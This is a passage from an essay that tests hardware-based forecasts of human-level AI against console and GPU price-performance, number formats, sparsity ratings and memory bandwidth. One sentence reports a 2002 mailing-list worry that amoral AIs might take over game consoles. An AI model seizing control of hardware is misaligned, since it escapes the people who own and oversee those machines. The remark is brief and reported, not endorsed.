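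Most of these series leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts 32-bit speed in 2024 dollars, counts the purchase price but not electricity or cooling. A card drawing 300 watts all year uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours, which costs nearly $400 at an assumed 15 cents each, so three years of electricity would cost more than a $1,000 machine. The chart also leaves out software improvements, which can make the same chip do more useful work.

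### How far the threshold moves the date

A hundredfold difference in the threshold, such as that between Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 10^16, equals 6.6 doublings. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans 13.3 doublings. How many years these take depends on the doubling time.

| Trend | Doubling time, years | Years for a hundredfold | Years from 10^13 to 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's rate for the late 1990s | 1.0 | 7 | 13 |
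| Kurzweil, 2024 | 1.3 | 9 | 18 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 11 | 23 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 | 13 | 27 |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 16 | 33 |
| AI Impacts, 32-bit, 2011–2020 | 5.1 | 34 | 68 |

Kurzweil allowed eight years for a thousandfold error in his threshold. At the measured rates of 1.7 to 2.5 years per doubling, such an error would correspond to 17 to 25 years.

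The formula can also start from current hardware. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 is 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 16 bits and multiplying by 1,000 gives about 9 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. If the doubling time stays at 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10^14 operations per second in 2026, 10^15 around 2032, 10^16 around 2037 and 10^17 around 2043. Uncertainty in the trend alone could put the 10^16 date anywhere from about 2035 to 2042.

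These dates assume that a buyer could purchase a $1,000 share of a data-centre chip, but an H100, one of the most widely sold AI chips, cost about $26,000 in 2025. The dates also assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, each date would be one doubling period earlier.

### Can the trend continue?

Moravec answered people who thought chips were about to stop improving by pointing to the mid-1970s. The smallest features on a chip were then approaching 3 micrometres, and experienced engineers wrote that progress would soon end. The features were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that made them, and heat and stray charges were getting worse. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. Moravec thought research laboratories had already developed the solutions while the worried engineers were busy perfecting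 existing processes.

By 1996 the worries had returned. Features were nearing 0.1 micrometres, transistors would soon be small enough for electrons to leak through, and a new factory cost almost a billion dollars. Moravec replied that factories were expensive because the industry was large and competitive, and that smaller plants could make the same chips at a higher price. He expected existing techniques to last another decade and shrink features below 0.1 micrometres, after which components that exploit quantum effects would begin to take over.

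He was right about the decade. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU, released in 2007, used a 90-nanometre (0.09-micrometre) process. But the quantum components haven't replaced silicon transistors. Kurzweil argues that this doesn't matter in the long run, because computing was getting cheaper long before the transistor existed and another technology can replace it. That is a reasonable inference from history, but we can't tell from it when the replacement will arrive, and a ten-year gap between technologies would wreck a forecast.

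Much of the recent improvement has come from sources other than smaller transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit a large part of it to tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers, which Nvidia added in 2017. Together with 16-bit hardware, these cores made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster. Chips also grew until they approached the largest area the manufacturing equipment can print at once, and since 2024 Nvidia has joined two of them into one processor. The power rating of its top processor rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Using shorter numbers also helped, but Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that this can continue. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit.

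Rising chip prices have offset part of the gain in speed. Across Nvidia's data-centre range, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years but release prices doubled every five, so speed per dollar took about two years to double. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a fixed budget of $1,000 buys only 37 times as much performance.

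A slowdown is a more likely problem for the forecast than the abrupt end that Moravec's doubters expected. It would delay high thresholds much more than low ones. Starting from $1,000 worth of hardware at the end of 2025, a petaflop is only 3.5 doublings away, so lengthening the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.5 years delays it from about 2032 to 2035. For 10^17, ten doublings away, the same slowdown moves the date from about 2043 to 2051. *Halfway to the Singularity* predicts that $1,000 will buy only 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second in 2045, which would mean that price-performance takes 11 to 22 years to grow tenfold. AI Impacts measured rates within that range in the 2010s, but AI chips have improved much faster since 2023.

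## Game consoles as the test case: from the Cell processor to today's machines

Game consoles suit the date formula better than most computers do. Desktop computers come in hundreds of versions and prices, but a console's maker picks one specification and one price, usually $400 or $500, and sells that machine for years. Consoles have also tended to offer a lot of computing for the money, because the maker spreads the cost of designing a special chip over tens of millions of machines and often sells the console at a loss, expecting to make the money back on games.

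To draw a three-dimensional scene, a console does the same few multiplications and additions for millions of points and pixels, many times a second, so designers fill its chip with arithmetic units that work in parallel. Neural networks and simulated neurons also need huge numbers of similar multiplications and additions. In 2001 the next PlayStation looked like it might be the first cheap machine to do them quickly.

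### The teraflop announcement

On 12 March 2001 IBM, Sony and Toshiba announced that they would spend more than $400 million over five years on a chip code-named Cell. In *Sony, IBM, Toshiba to jointly develop 'supercomputer-on-a-chip'* (Semiconductor Digest, 2001), the companies promised "teraflops" of processing power and consumer devices more powerful than Deep Blue. IT World Canada reported a more modest goal of a one-teraflop chip within five years. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, or about three teraflops, so by that measure a one-teraflop chip would have had only a third of its power.

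On the same day, the news reached the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would radically improve human life. Atkins (2001), in *Teraflops consumer chips by 2006*, wrote that the chips would be over 500 times as fast as the best PC processors. Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, passed on a comment from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that if the story was true, a "medium-sized research project" would definitely be able to buy enough computing power for "true AI" by 2005–2007, but he added that this was only the hardware.

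Yudkowsky was writing about a research budget, which makes his forecast much easier to meet than one about a household budget. He gave no threshold, but a project that spent $1 million on one-teraflop machines at $500 each would get 2,000 of them, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total. That is twenty times Moravec's threshold and a fifth of Kurzweil's, so the claim was reasonable if the chip arrived as advertised.

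The advertised speed was doubtful. A 500-fold gain in five years is nine doublings, or one every 6.7 months, while Moravec's fastest rate for the whole industry was one every 12 months. A new design can jump ahead of the trend by giving more of the chip to arithmetic, but only once, so the jump is weak evidence about later progress.

In *TECH*, an August 2002 mailing-list post, Bradbury expected consoles to reach about one teraflop by 2005 and put the brain at "probably ~a petaflop". He wasn't sure he was happy about this, partly because amoral AIs might take over the consoles. He gave no date for a petaflop console, but it would take ten doublings from one teraflop. Starting in 2005, that would mean 2015 at one doubling a year or 2020 at one every 18 months.

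### What Sony shipped

The Cell chip combined an ordinary processor core with eight small cores built for arithmetic. Moss, in *The PlayStation Supercomputer*, reports that Ken Kutaragi, who ran Sony's console business, had refused a design with six small cores because "Eight is a beautiful number." The prototype that Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) and its partners disclosed in February 2005 had 234 million transistors and ran at more than 4 GHz. The version for the PlayStation 3 ran at 3.2 GHz and used seven of the small cores. Sony kept the eighth in reserve so that it could still sell a chip with a flaw in one core.

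Each small core works on four 32-bit numbers at once, and can multiply and add in the same tick of the clock. That makes eight operations per tick:

3.2 × 10^9 × 8 = 2.56 × 10^10 FLOP/s

Seven small cores and a similar unit in the main core give eight times this, about 205 gigaflops (a gigaflop is 10^9 FLOP/s). Sony's figure was 218. The chip was therefore about a fifth as fast as the one-teraflop goal. It was still a hundredfold gain in less than six years over the PC processors of 2001, which ran at about 2 gigaflops if Atkins's comparison was right.

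In May 2005 Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) advertised a much higher number for the PlayStation 3, "2 teraflops", with 218 gigaflops from Cell and 1.8 teraflops from the graphics chip. But the programmable part of the graphics chip runs at only about 230 gigaflops. The rest presumably counts circuits that each do one fixed step in drawing a picture, which other programs can't use. Adding the programmable part to Cell gives a fairer total of about 0.45 teraflops. *PlayStation®4 (PS4™) Launches November 15 in North America* (2013) gives the PlayStation 4's speed as 1.84 teraflops, so by Sony's two figures the new console was slower than the old one.

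Scientists at Berkeley Lab tested the Cell chip before the console went on sale. They ran several common scientific calculations, including matrix multiplication, on a performance model and a simulator of the chip (*A Processor for the PlayStation has Supercomputing Promise*, 2006). Cell was on average eight times as fast as the AMD and Intel server processors of the day, and at least eight times as energy-efficient. The researchers had optimised these small programs by hand, so everyday software would have gained less.

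The tests also showed that Cell was much slower with 64-bit numbers, which most scientific programs use. Its peak at that precision was 14.6 gigaflops, a fourteenth of its 32-bit speed. This matters less for matching a brain, since Carlsmith guessed that even 8 bits would be enough for a synapse.

In *You Are Here* (2005), a robotics blogger plotted the Cell processor at 200 gigaflops on Moravec's chart of computers and animals, and concluded that a robot with two of the chips would fall somewhere between a mouse and a monkey. He admitted that Cell didn't quite belong on the chart, because Moravec had plotted only general-purpose machines. He expected the computing power for human-level intelligence by 2030, but warned that the software might take substantially longer.

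### Consoles as supercomputers

The PlayStation 3 was cheap enough, at about $500, that researchers bought it to do science. Gaurav Khanna, an astrophysicist who simulates black holes, started with eight consoles that Sony gave him. He told Moss that one $400 PlayStation did the work of 16 to 32 cores in a server costing several thousand dollars. The US Air Force then linked 1,760 consoles into the Condor Cluster, which cost $2 million and could perform 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 500 teraflops. The Cell chips, at 218 gigaflops each, account for only about 380 teraflops of that, so other processors in the cluster presumably supplied the rest.

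The Condor Cluster is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, though it came a few years late. It had five times the computing speed that Moravec estimated for the brain, on a budget that a medium-sized project could afford. Its memory fell far short of his estimate of 100 terabytes. Each console had 512 megabytes, half of it reserved for graphics, so all 1,760 together had less than a terabyte.

Volunteers reached a petaflop even earlier. Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates proteins on idle home computers, was the first computing platform to reach a petaflop in 32-bit arithmetic, and PlayStation 3s supplied 74 percent of its speed. The consoles were scattered around the world and connected by home internet lines, which works for protein simulations because they split into independent pieces. It would not work for a simulated brain, because every part has to exchange spikes with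 the others many times a second.

IBM built Roadrunner, the Los Alamos supercomputer, in 2008 as a single machine with fast connections, using 12,960 Cell chips and several thousand AMD processors. It was the first computer to sustain a petaflop on Linpack, a standard test of 64-bit arithmetic. According to GamesRadar's *PS3 Cell chip powers record-smashing supercomputer* (2008), the previous record was 478 teraflops, set by a Blue Gene machine with 212,992 processors. Roadrunner's speed works out to up to 77 gigaflops per Cell chip, five times the 64-bit peak of the PlayStation's chip, because IBM had redesigned the part that was weak in the Berkeley tests.

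The $100 million spent on Roadrunner would have bought 200,000 PlayStations with a combined 32-bit peak of more than 40 petaflops, but without Roadrunner's network, extra memory or 64-bit speed. The price of Roadrunner's performance has to halve 16.6 times to fall from $100 million to $1,000. At the 1.7 years per doubling that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, that takes until about 2036.

### Console speeds since 2006

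The table lists each PlayStation since 2006 that was faster than earlier models, with two Xboxes for comparison. Speeds are peak rates for 32-bit arithmetic, and prices are US launch prices, not adjusted for inflation.

| Console | Year | Launch price | Teraflops | Gigaflops per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 (Cell only) | 2006 | $500 | 0.218 | 0.4 |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | $400 | 1.84 | 4.6 |
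| Xbox One | 2013 | $500 | 1.31 | 2.6 |
| PlayStation 4 Pro | 2016 | $400 | 4.20 | 10.5 |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | $500 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| Xbox Series X | 2020 | $500 | 12 | 24 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2024 | $700 | 16.7 | 23.9 |

From 2013 on, the figures are for the graphics processor, which does nearly all the arithmetic in a modern console. The calculation is the same kind as for Cell. By the specifications in bit-tech's *Sony unveils PS5 hardware specs*, the PlayStation 5 has 36 compute units running at up to 2.23 GHz. Each unit handles 64 numbers at a time, and again a combined multiply and add counts as two operations:

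36 × 64 × 2 × 2.23 × 10^9 = 1.03 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The Xbox Series X has 52 compute units running at 1.825 GHz, a lower clock speed than the PlayStation 5's, which gives it 12 teraflops. The PlayStation 5's clock speed varies, so PlayStation Blog's *Unveiling New Details of PlayStation 5* (2020) lists 10.3 teraflops at the highest frequency. GameSpot's *Here's How Many TFLOPs PS5 Has* reports that Mark Cerny, the console's lead architect, thought the public's focus on teraflops was misleading.

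Cerny had to correct the number for the PlayStation 5 Pro as well. Before the console went on sale, a leaker put its speed at 33.5 teraflops, assuming that the chip used more of AMD's newer graphics design than it does. Harper, in *PlayStation 5 Pro specifications thoroughly explained, 'FLOPflation' debunked*, reports Cerny's figure of 16.7, about half as much. Sony's manual has the same number, according to VGC's *The official PlayStation 5 Pro specifications have been revealed*. A forecast using the leaked figure would have had console speed doubling every 2.3 years between 2020 and 2024, instead of every 5.7 years.

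### When would a console reach a petaflop?

A forecaster in 2006 could have started from Cell's 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A petaflop is 5,000 times as fast, or 12.3 doublings, so the forecast would have been about 2018 if speed doubled every 12 months and 2031 if it doubled every 24.

The first forecast put a petaflop console in 2018, but the fastest PlayStation that year ran at 4.2 teraflops, about 240 times too slow. The forecast that assumes a doubling every 24 months has not failed yet, but consoles are well behind it. It implies 102 teraflops by 2024, just over Moravec's threshold, and the PlayStation 5 Pro has a sixth of that.

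Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the five PlayStation speeds gives a doubling time of 2.8 years. The doubling time rises to 3.3 years if we count the PlayStation 3's programmable graphics circuits along with Cell, and to 5.3 years if we use the 2 teraflops Sony advertised for that console. The Xbox improved faster, doubling every 2.2 years between 2013 and 2020, partly because the Xbox One was slow for its time.

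| Start from | Doubling time | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell, 2006 | 1 year | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 |
| Cell, 2006 | 2 years | 2024 | 2031 | 2037 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro, 2024 | 2.8 years, the fitted rate | 2031 | 2041 | 2050 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro, 2024 | 5.7 years, the rate since 2020 | 2039 | 2058 | 2077 |

The last row rests on two machines from the same generation, so it is more of a warning than a forecast. The third row is the best guess of the four. At 3.3 years per doubling, its dates would be two to five years later. The 2005 blogger's estimate holds up well, since he allowed 25 years for the nine doublings between Cell and Moravec's threshold, or 2.8 years per doubling.

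Consoles also improve in steps, which a smooth trend line doesn't show. New PlayStation generations came out in 2006, 2013 and 2020. If the next one comes out in 2027 or 2028 and the one after it seven years later, a standard console might not reach 10^14 until about 2035, although an upgraded mid-generation model could get there sooner.

### Power, cost and long generations

A console has to sit in a living room without overheating or making too much noise, which limits how much power it can draw. Sony gives a maximum of 250 watts for the PlayStation 4, and Sony Interactive Entertainment (2016) gives 310 for the PlayStation 4 Pro. The Pro was 2.3 times as fast, mostly because it did 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt. At the Pro's efficiency, a petaflop console would draw 74 kilowatts. To fit a petaflop into 310 watts, engineers would have to double that efficiency almost eight times.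 The power of Nvidia's top processors has risen past a kilowatt, but those go into data centres with industrial cooling.

Chip cost is the second limit. A larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw, so the cost of a working one rises faster than its area. Sony could discard one small core on each Cell chip, but it still lost billions selling the PlayStation 3 below cost. Khanna told Moss about plans for a second Cell with 32 small cores and four main ones. At the first chip's clock speed, it would have run at about 920 gigaflops, nearly the teraflop of the 2001 reports. He had heard that the project died when Sony stopped paying for it. Programmers had also found Cell difficult, because they had to write software that would run on nothing else.

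Sony has since used processors based on AMD's standard designs. These are easier to program, but consoles no longer have a big lead over other hardware. DFC Intelligence compared the $399 PlayStation 4 Pro with Nvidia's GTX 1080, a $599 graphics card rated at 9 teraflops. The card gave about 15 gigaflops per dollar and the console 10.5, although the card's price didn't include the computer needed to run it.

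The most surprising change is that prices, which used to fall during a console's life, now rise. The PlayStation 5 cost $499 at launch, according to Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation 5 Launches this November at $399 for PS5 Digital Edition* (2020). The PS5 Pro was priced at $699.99, according to PlayStation Blog's *Welcome PlayStation 5 Pro, the most visually impressive way to play games* (2024). In April 2026 Sony raised the price of the PS5 to $649.99 and the Pro to $899.99, according to PlayStation Blog's *(For Southeast Asia) New Price Changes for PS5, PS5 Pro*. Microsoft's third increase in fifteen months took the Xbox Series X to $799.99 in August, according to Gematsu's *Xbox Series global price increase announced* (2026). That is $300 more than in 2020, according to VGC's *Microsoft is raising the price of Xbox consoles by $100-$150*.

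At the new prices, the PlayStation 5 gives 15.8 gigaflops per dollar, the Pro 18.6 and the Series X 15. All three are below the 20.6 that the PlayStation 5 gave six years earlier. Inflation explains part of the drop, perhaps most of it for the PlayStation 5, but even after adjusting for inflation, console buyers have gained almost nothing since 2020. The date formula assumes steady gains, which have stopped in this market.

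Sony blamed its price changes on "continued pressures in the global economic landscape" in PlayStation Blog's *New Price Changes for PS5, PS5 Pro, and PlayStation Portal remote player*. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Rolls Out Steep Xbox Console Price Hikes Across Europe*, Microsoft said that the cost of memory and storage for its consoles had risen more than 2.5 times and that it expected the cost to double again by autumn 2027. AI companies are buying much of the memory, which is making the home computers in these forecasts more expensive.

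The next generation will probably be faster, but at a much higher price. In November 2026, Sony's finance chief said work on the PS6 was on schedule (Croft, 2026, *PS6 Development on Track, Sony Making 'Solid Progress' Towards Next-Gen*). A month earlier, its chief executive had said the company hadn't decided on a date or a price (indy100, *PS6 LIVE*). Microsoft has confirmed a new Xbox, code-named Project Helix. *Next-Gen Xbox Project Helix Targets 2028 Release, $1,200 to $1,800 Price* (Jawad, 2026) relays a *Fortune* report of those plans, and the price could be lower if Microsoft subsidises the machine.

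Neither Sony nor Microsoft has announced a speed for its next console. yasimas (2026), in *PS6のスペック新情報、GPUは次世代Xbox以下？*, reports a leaker's figures of 40 teraflops for the next PlayStation and 56 for Helix. Both are close to the fitted trend, which gives 45 for 2028. Raw speed may matter less to console makers than it did in 2006. T3's *Xbox reveals key Project Helix details* describes Microsoft's interest in neural rendering, which uses AI to generate some frames so that weaker hardware can run a demanding game.

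If the leak and the *Fortune* report are both right, Helix will give 31 to 47 gigaflops per dollar, 1.3 to 1.9 times the 24 that the Series X gave in 2020. Moravec's $1,000 would then buy 31 to 47 teraflops of console computing at the end of 2028, a third to a half of his threshold, about a year before his deadline of 2030.

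## When a consumer device counts as a petaflop computer

Even the next Xbox will probably fall short of 10^14 FLOP/s, but Nvidia already sells a 1.2-kilogram desktop computer, the DGX Spark, as a petaflop machine. Nvidia's partners now offer laptops with the same rating, according to IT-Online's *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (2026). Roadrunner sustained a petaflop on 64-bit numbers in 2008, while the Spark's figure is a theoretical peak for 4-bit numbers and includes operations that the chip skips.

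### One chip, many speeds

The number in a format's name is how many bits it uses to store each value. FP64 keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, FP32 about 7 and FP16 about 3. FP4 has only sixteen bit patterns. In Nvidia's version, a value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and each small block of values shares a scaling factor. Multiplying values with fewer bits takes less circuitry, so a chip can do more multiplications at once.

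Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has a different speed for each format. These are the peak figures that Nvidia gives:

| Format | Teraflops | Teraflops with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.6 | – |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 105 | – |
| FP16, tensor cores | 419 | 838 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 838 | 1,676 |
| FP4, tensor cores | 1,676 | 3,352 |

The highest figure is about 2,000 times the lowest. The FP32 figure comes from the same calculation as a console's. The card has 21,760 cores, each of which can multiply and add in one tick of a 2.407 GHz clock:

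21,760 × 2 × 2.407 × 10^9 = 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s

Nvidia included a few FP64 circuits only so that programs that need them run correctly. Matching Roadrunner's petaflop in FP64 would take more than 600 of these cards.

The tensor cores add the products of their multiplications into running totals, and their speed also depends on the precision of those totals. The FP16 and FP8 figures in the table assume 16-bit totals, and using 32-bit totals would halve both.

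The ratings in the sparsity column apply to neural networks in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The tensor cores can then skip the zeros and finish in half the time, and Nvidia doubles the rating by counting the skipped multiplications as if the cores had done them. A network benefits only if somebody has trimmed it to fit this pattern.

Shorter formats can make progress look faster than it is. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, has no FP4 rating, so its highest figure is 1,321 teraflops, for FP8 with sparsity. The RTX 5090's highest figure, for FP4, is 2.5 times that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compared the two cards at FP8 and found a gain of only 27 percent. The cards came out a little over two years apart, so performance would double in about 1.7 years going by the highest figures, but in more than six years going by the FP8 figures.

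### Peak and sustained speed

All of these are peak speeds. A program can get close to them if it only multiplies numbers that are already on the chip. *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports that the Spark's chip reached 101 to 102 percent of its rated FP4 speed. This required an instruction that packs two numbers into each byte. The instruction that programmers would naturally try first ran at half the speed.

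Real programs speed up by less than the increase in rated speed. Nvidia reports that an RTX 4090 takes 15 seconds to generate a picture with the image model FLUX.dev at FP16, and an RTX 5090 takes just over five seconds at FP4. The RTX 5090's rating at FP4 is five times the RTX 4090's at FP16, but it generates the picture only about three times as fast.

A measured speed can look low when it is compared with the wrong peak. In October 2025 PC Gamer reported that John Carmack, the programmer known for the game *Doom*, had complained that his Spark delivered about half its quoted speed. He had assumed that a petaflop of sparse FP4 equals 125 teraflops of BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, without sparsity. For the RTX 5090, which has the same generation of tensor cores, Nvidia's table lists BF16 only with 32-bit totals, at half the rate his conversion would give. By that ratio the Spark's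 BF16 rating would be about 62 teraflops, and his machine may have been running close to that speed.

Carmack also noticed that his Spark drew only 100 watts, less than half the 240 he took to be its rating. Nvidia's specifications give 240 watts for the power supply and 140 for the chip, so the machine was closer to its limit than he thought. Overheating may still have slowed it down, since he said it got quite hot.

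### Which speed to compare with a synapse

The right precision at which to rate a device depends on how the forecaster derived the threshold. Carlsmith's estimate counts spikes arriving at synapses, and he guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for them. He based that guess on synapses having between two and a hundred distinguishable strengths, which take one to seven bits to store, so FP4 would cover the lower part of the range and FP8 all of it. Rounding to 8 bits also adds little error compared with a synapse's own unreliability. FP8 therefore seems the fairest choice, though FP4 is defensible.

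The computer's rating should exclude the sparsity multiplier, which counts operations the computer skips, because Carlsmith's count also leaves out every synapse where no spike has arrived. The sparsity feature couldn't be used to skip those silent synapses anyway, since it needs the zeros to be in a fixed pattern among the weights, and spikes can arrive at any synapse.

The closest match to Moravec's threshold is the FP32 speed of a device's ordinary cores. He based the threshold on robot vision programs, which fetch, compare and branch as well as multiply, and tensor cores can't run such programs. Even FP32 speed overstates performance by his measure, because it counts a combined multiply and add as two operations where Moravec would have counted one instruction.

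### The two devices against the three thresholds

The DGX Spark went on sale in October 2025. Nvidia gives only the FP4 figure with sparsity, but the RTX 5090's ratios imply 500 teraflops at FP4 without sparsity, 250 at FP8 and about 31 at FP32.

| | GeForce RTX 5090 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Reached at FP32 | Reached at FP8, but not at FP32 |
| 10^15 | Reached at FP4; 84 percent of the way at FP8 | Reached only at FP4 with sparsity |
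| 10^16 | Not reached; highest rating 3.4 × 10^15 | Not reached; highest rating 10^15 |
| Launch | January 2025, $1,999 | October 2025, $3,999 |
| Price in late 2026 | From about $6,600 | $6,995 |

The year in which a consumer graphics card first reached 10^14 operations per second depends on the number format. At FP16, the RTX 3090 reached it in 2020 with 142 teraflops. At FP32, the RTX 4090 fell short with 83 teraflops, and the RTX 5090 reached it in 2025. A gaming card first exceeded 10^15 in 2022 if sparse FP8 counts, or in 2025 if the test is FP4 without sparsity. Neither card is a petaflop computer at FP8 without sparsity, the rating that best suits a synapse.

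Both devices have become much more expensive. Nvidia raised the Spark's price to $4,699 in February 2026 because of a memory shortage, according to its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). By October it was $6,995, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. Nvidia also has a consumer version, the RTX Spark, with up to a petaflop and up to 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory. CGMagazine's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark Desktops Are Finally Here* (2026) lists MSI's desktop models from $3,000, though the cheapest may not have the full speed or memory.

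In mid-November 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 at the retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Two weeks later TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000* reported that a complete PC containing the card was selling for $7,999, a dollar less than the card alone. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reported that German prices had just started to fall, from almost €9,000 for some models to a low of €7,176.

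Nvidia has a strong reason to use the RTX 5090's chips elsewhere. It sells the same chip configuration, with more memory, in a workstation card that one reseller lists at $17,999, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Nvidia denies discontinuing the RTX 5090.

At these prices, whether a PC meets Moravec's $1,000 condition depends on the number format. The $7,999 PC provides 105 teraflops of FP8 per $1,000, just above his threshold, but only 13 teraflops of FP32. By the stricter FP32 measure, buyers were closer to his threshold in early 2025 than they are now. At the card's launch price, $1,000 bought 52 teraflops of FP32, not counting the rest of the computer.

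### A hundred million megabytes

Consumer devices fall much further short of the brain in memory than in speed. At Moravec's figure of one byte per synapse, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, which is in line with his rule of one megabyte per MIPS.

The rule of one megabyte per MIPS came from what customers would accept. Moravec's example was the Macintosh, which Apple introduced in 1984 with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte. People considered it very fast, though it could only run small programs. Apple later sold equally fast models with more memory, which ran larger programs more slowly. The one with a megabyte "verged on slow", and the one with four megabytes was intolerably slow. At one megabyte per MIPS, a computer goes through its memory in about a second, which Moravec thought suited a machine that works with people.

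By Moravec's rule, a computer rated at a petaflop should have 1,000 TB of memory, nearly 8,000 times the Spark's 128 GB. The RTX 5090 has only 32 GB. Moravec expected exceptions, such as audio and video processors with many MIPS per megabyte. Graphics cards were developed from machines of that kind.

Storing Moravec's 100 terabytes would take about 3,100 RTX 5090s, costing about $20 million, or about 780 Sparks, costing $5.5 million. According to HotHardware, a version of the Spark with the same chip and half the memory costs $4,999, so the other 64 GB adds about $2,000, or $31 per gigabyte. At that rate, 100 terabytes of memory alone would cost about $3 million.

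Moravec assumed one byte per synapse. Using four bits instead would halve the total, while ten times as many synapses, which many estimates allow, would raise it to a petabyte. A program that does the brain's work in its own way may need much less. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the brain's function would take 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, which would fit in ten Sparks costing about $70,000. The largest of these estimates is 800 times the smallest, so it is much safer to say that a Spark has too little memory than to say how much would be enough.

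### Reading the memory once

A neural network's weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, and the processor has to fetch them before it can multiply anything, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can work. Nvidia gives the Spark's bandwidth as 273 GB per second, so reading all of its memory once takes

128 GB ÷ 273 GB per second = 0.47 seconds

In that time the processor could do 4.7 × 10^14 operations at its advertised speed, or about 3,700 for every byte it reads. Few programs do that many operations on each byte. The RTX 5090 has much faster memory, at 1,792 GB per second, so it can read its 32 GB in 0.018 seconds.

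The Spark can read its entire memory in about half a second, close to the one second that Moravec wanted. If we count one operation for each byte it fetches, it runs at about 270,000 MIPS. With 128,000 megabytes of memory, it is fairly well balanced by his rule, but it has only about 1/370 of the speed he estimated for the brain.

Language models show how much this matters in practice. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a conventional "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. For a dense model with 27 billion weights stored in 4 bits each, the processor must read 13.5 GB and do about 54 billion operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The Spark's memory can supply the weights 20 times a second, so the Spark can generate at most 20 tokens a second for one user. That takes about 1.1 teraflops, or 0.2 percent of the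 Spark's FP4 speed without sparsity. The RTX 5090 could generate about 130 tokens a second and would still use less than half a percent of its rated speed.

One common way to get more out of the same memory is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. HotHardware found that mid-sized dense models run rather slowly on the Spark's type of memory, while a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time runs fast.

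The other way is to serve several requests at once, so that the processor can use each weight several times after fetching it. *SiliconBench* (2026) tested this on a Spark with a small model of 0.6 billion weights at 16-bit precision. With the serving program vLLM, the Spark produced 103 tokens a second for one request and 796 for sixteen at once. Its memory could support only about 230 if it had to fetch every weight again for each token. But generating text at 796 tokens a second still takes only about one teraflop of arithmetic. The software also matters, since another program, llama.cpp, only doubled its output with sixteen requests.

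A simulated brain would put much more strain on memory. If 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second, and the program has to fetch a one-byte weight for each, it needs 10,000 to 1,000,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 has less than a fifth of the lowest figure, and the Spark about a thirty-seventh. By this measure, no consumer device has reached even the bottom of Carlsmith's range, which he calculated assuming that memory and bandwidth would not be limits.

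Linking machines solves the problem of capacity more easily than the problem of communication. The Spark's network connection carries 200 gigabits (25 GB) a second, about a tenth of what its memory delivers. In a group of 780 Sparks, most spikes would have to cross the network unless the program kept strongly connected neurons on the same machine.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed in gaming cards, as it has in hardware generally. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, FP32 speed rose 2.9-fold and bandwidth 1.9-fold, while memory capacity grew by a third.

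The limit is less severe for programs that use the same weights many times. An image-recognition network applies one small set of weights at every position in a picture, and Moravec's robot vision programs ran the same few edge and motion detectors a million times per image. Such programs can keep the arithmetic units much busier, so the rated speed is a better guide to their actual speed. If most of the brain's work can be done this way, the RTX 5090 is close to Moravec's threshold in practice as well as in rated speed, but if that work takes a separate weight for every synapse, the card is thousands of times too small.

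## Whether enough hardware gives human-level abilities

Supercomputers had passed 10^15 operations per second by 2008, and human-level AI had not appeared. In 1988 Moravec put the brain at 10^13 and expected supercomputers to be that fast by about 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) treats this as a forecast of human-level AI and says the hardware arrived in 2008. It must have arrived earlier, because by 2005 IBM was building Blue Gene/L, with a projected speed 36 times Moravec's figure. The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that abilities arrive as soon as the hardware does. But hardware may still determine when abilities arrive, after a delay.

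### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

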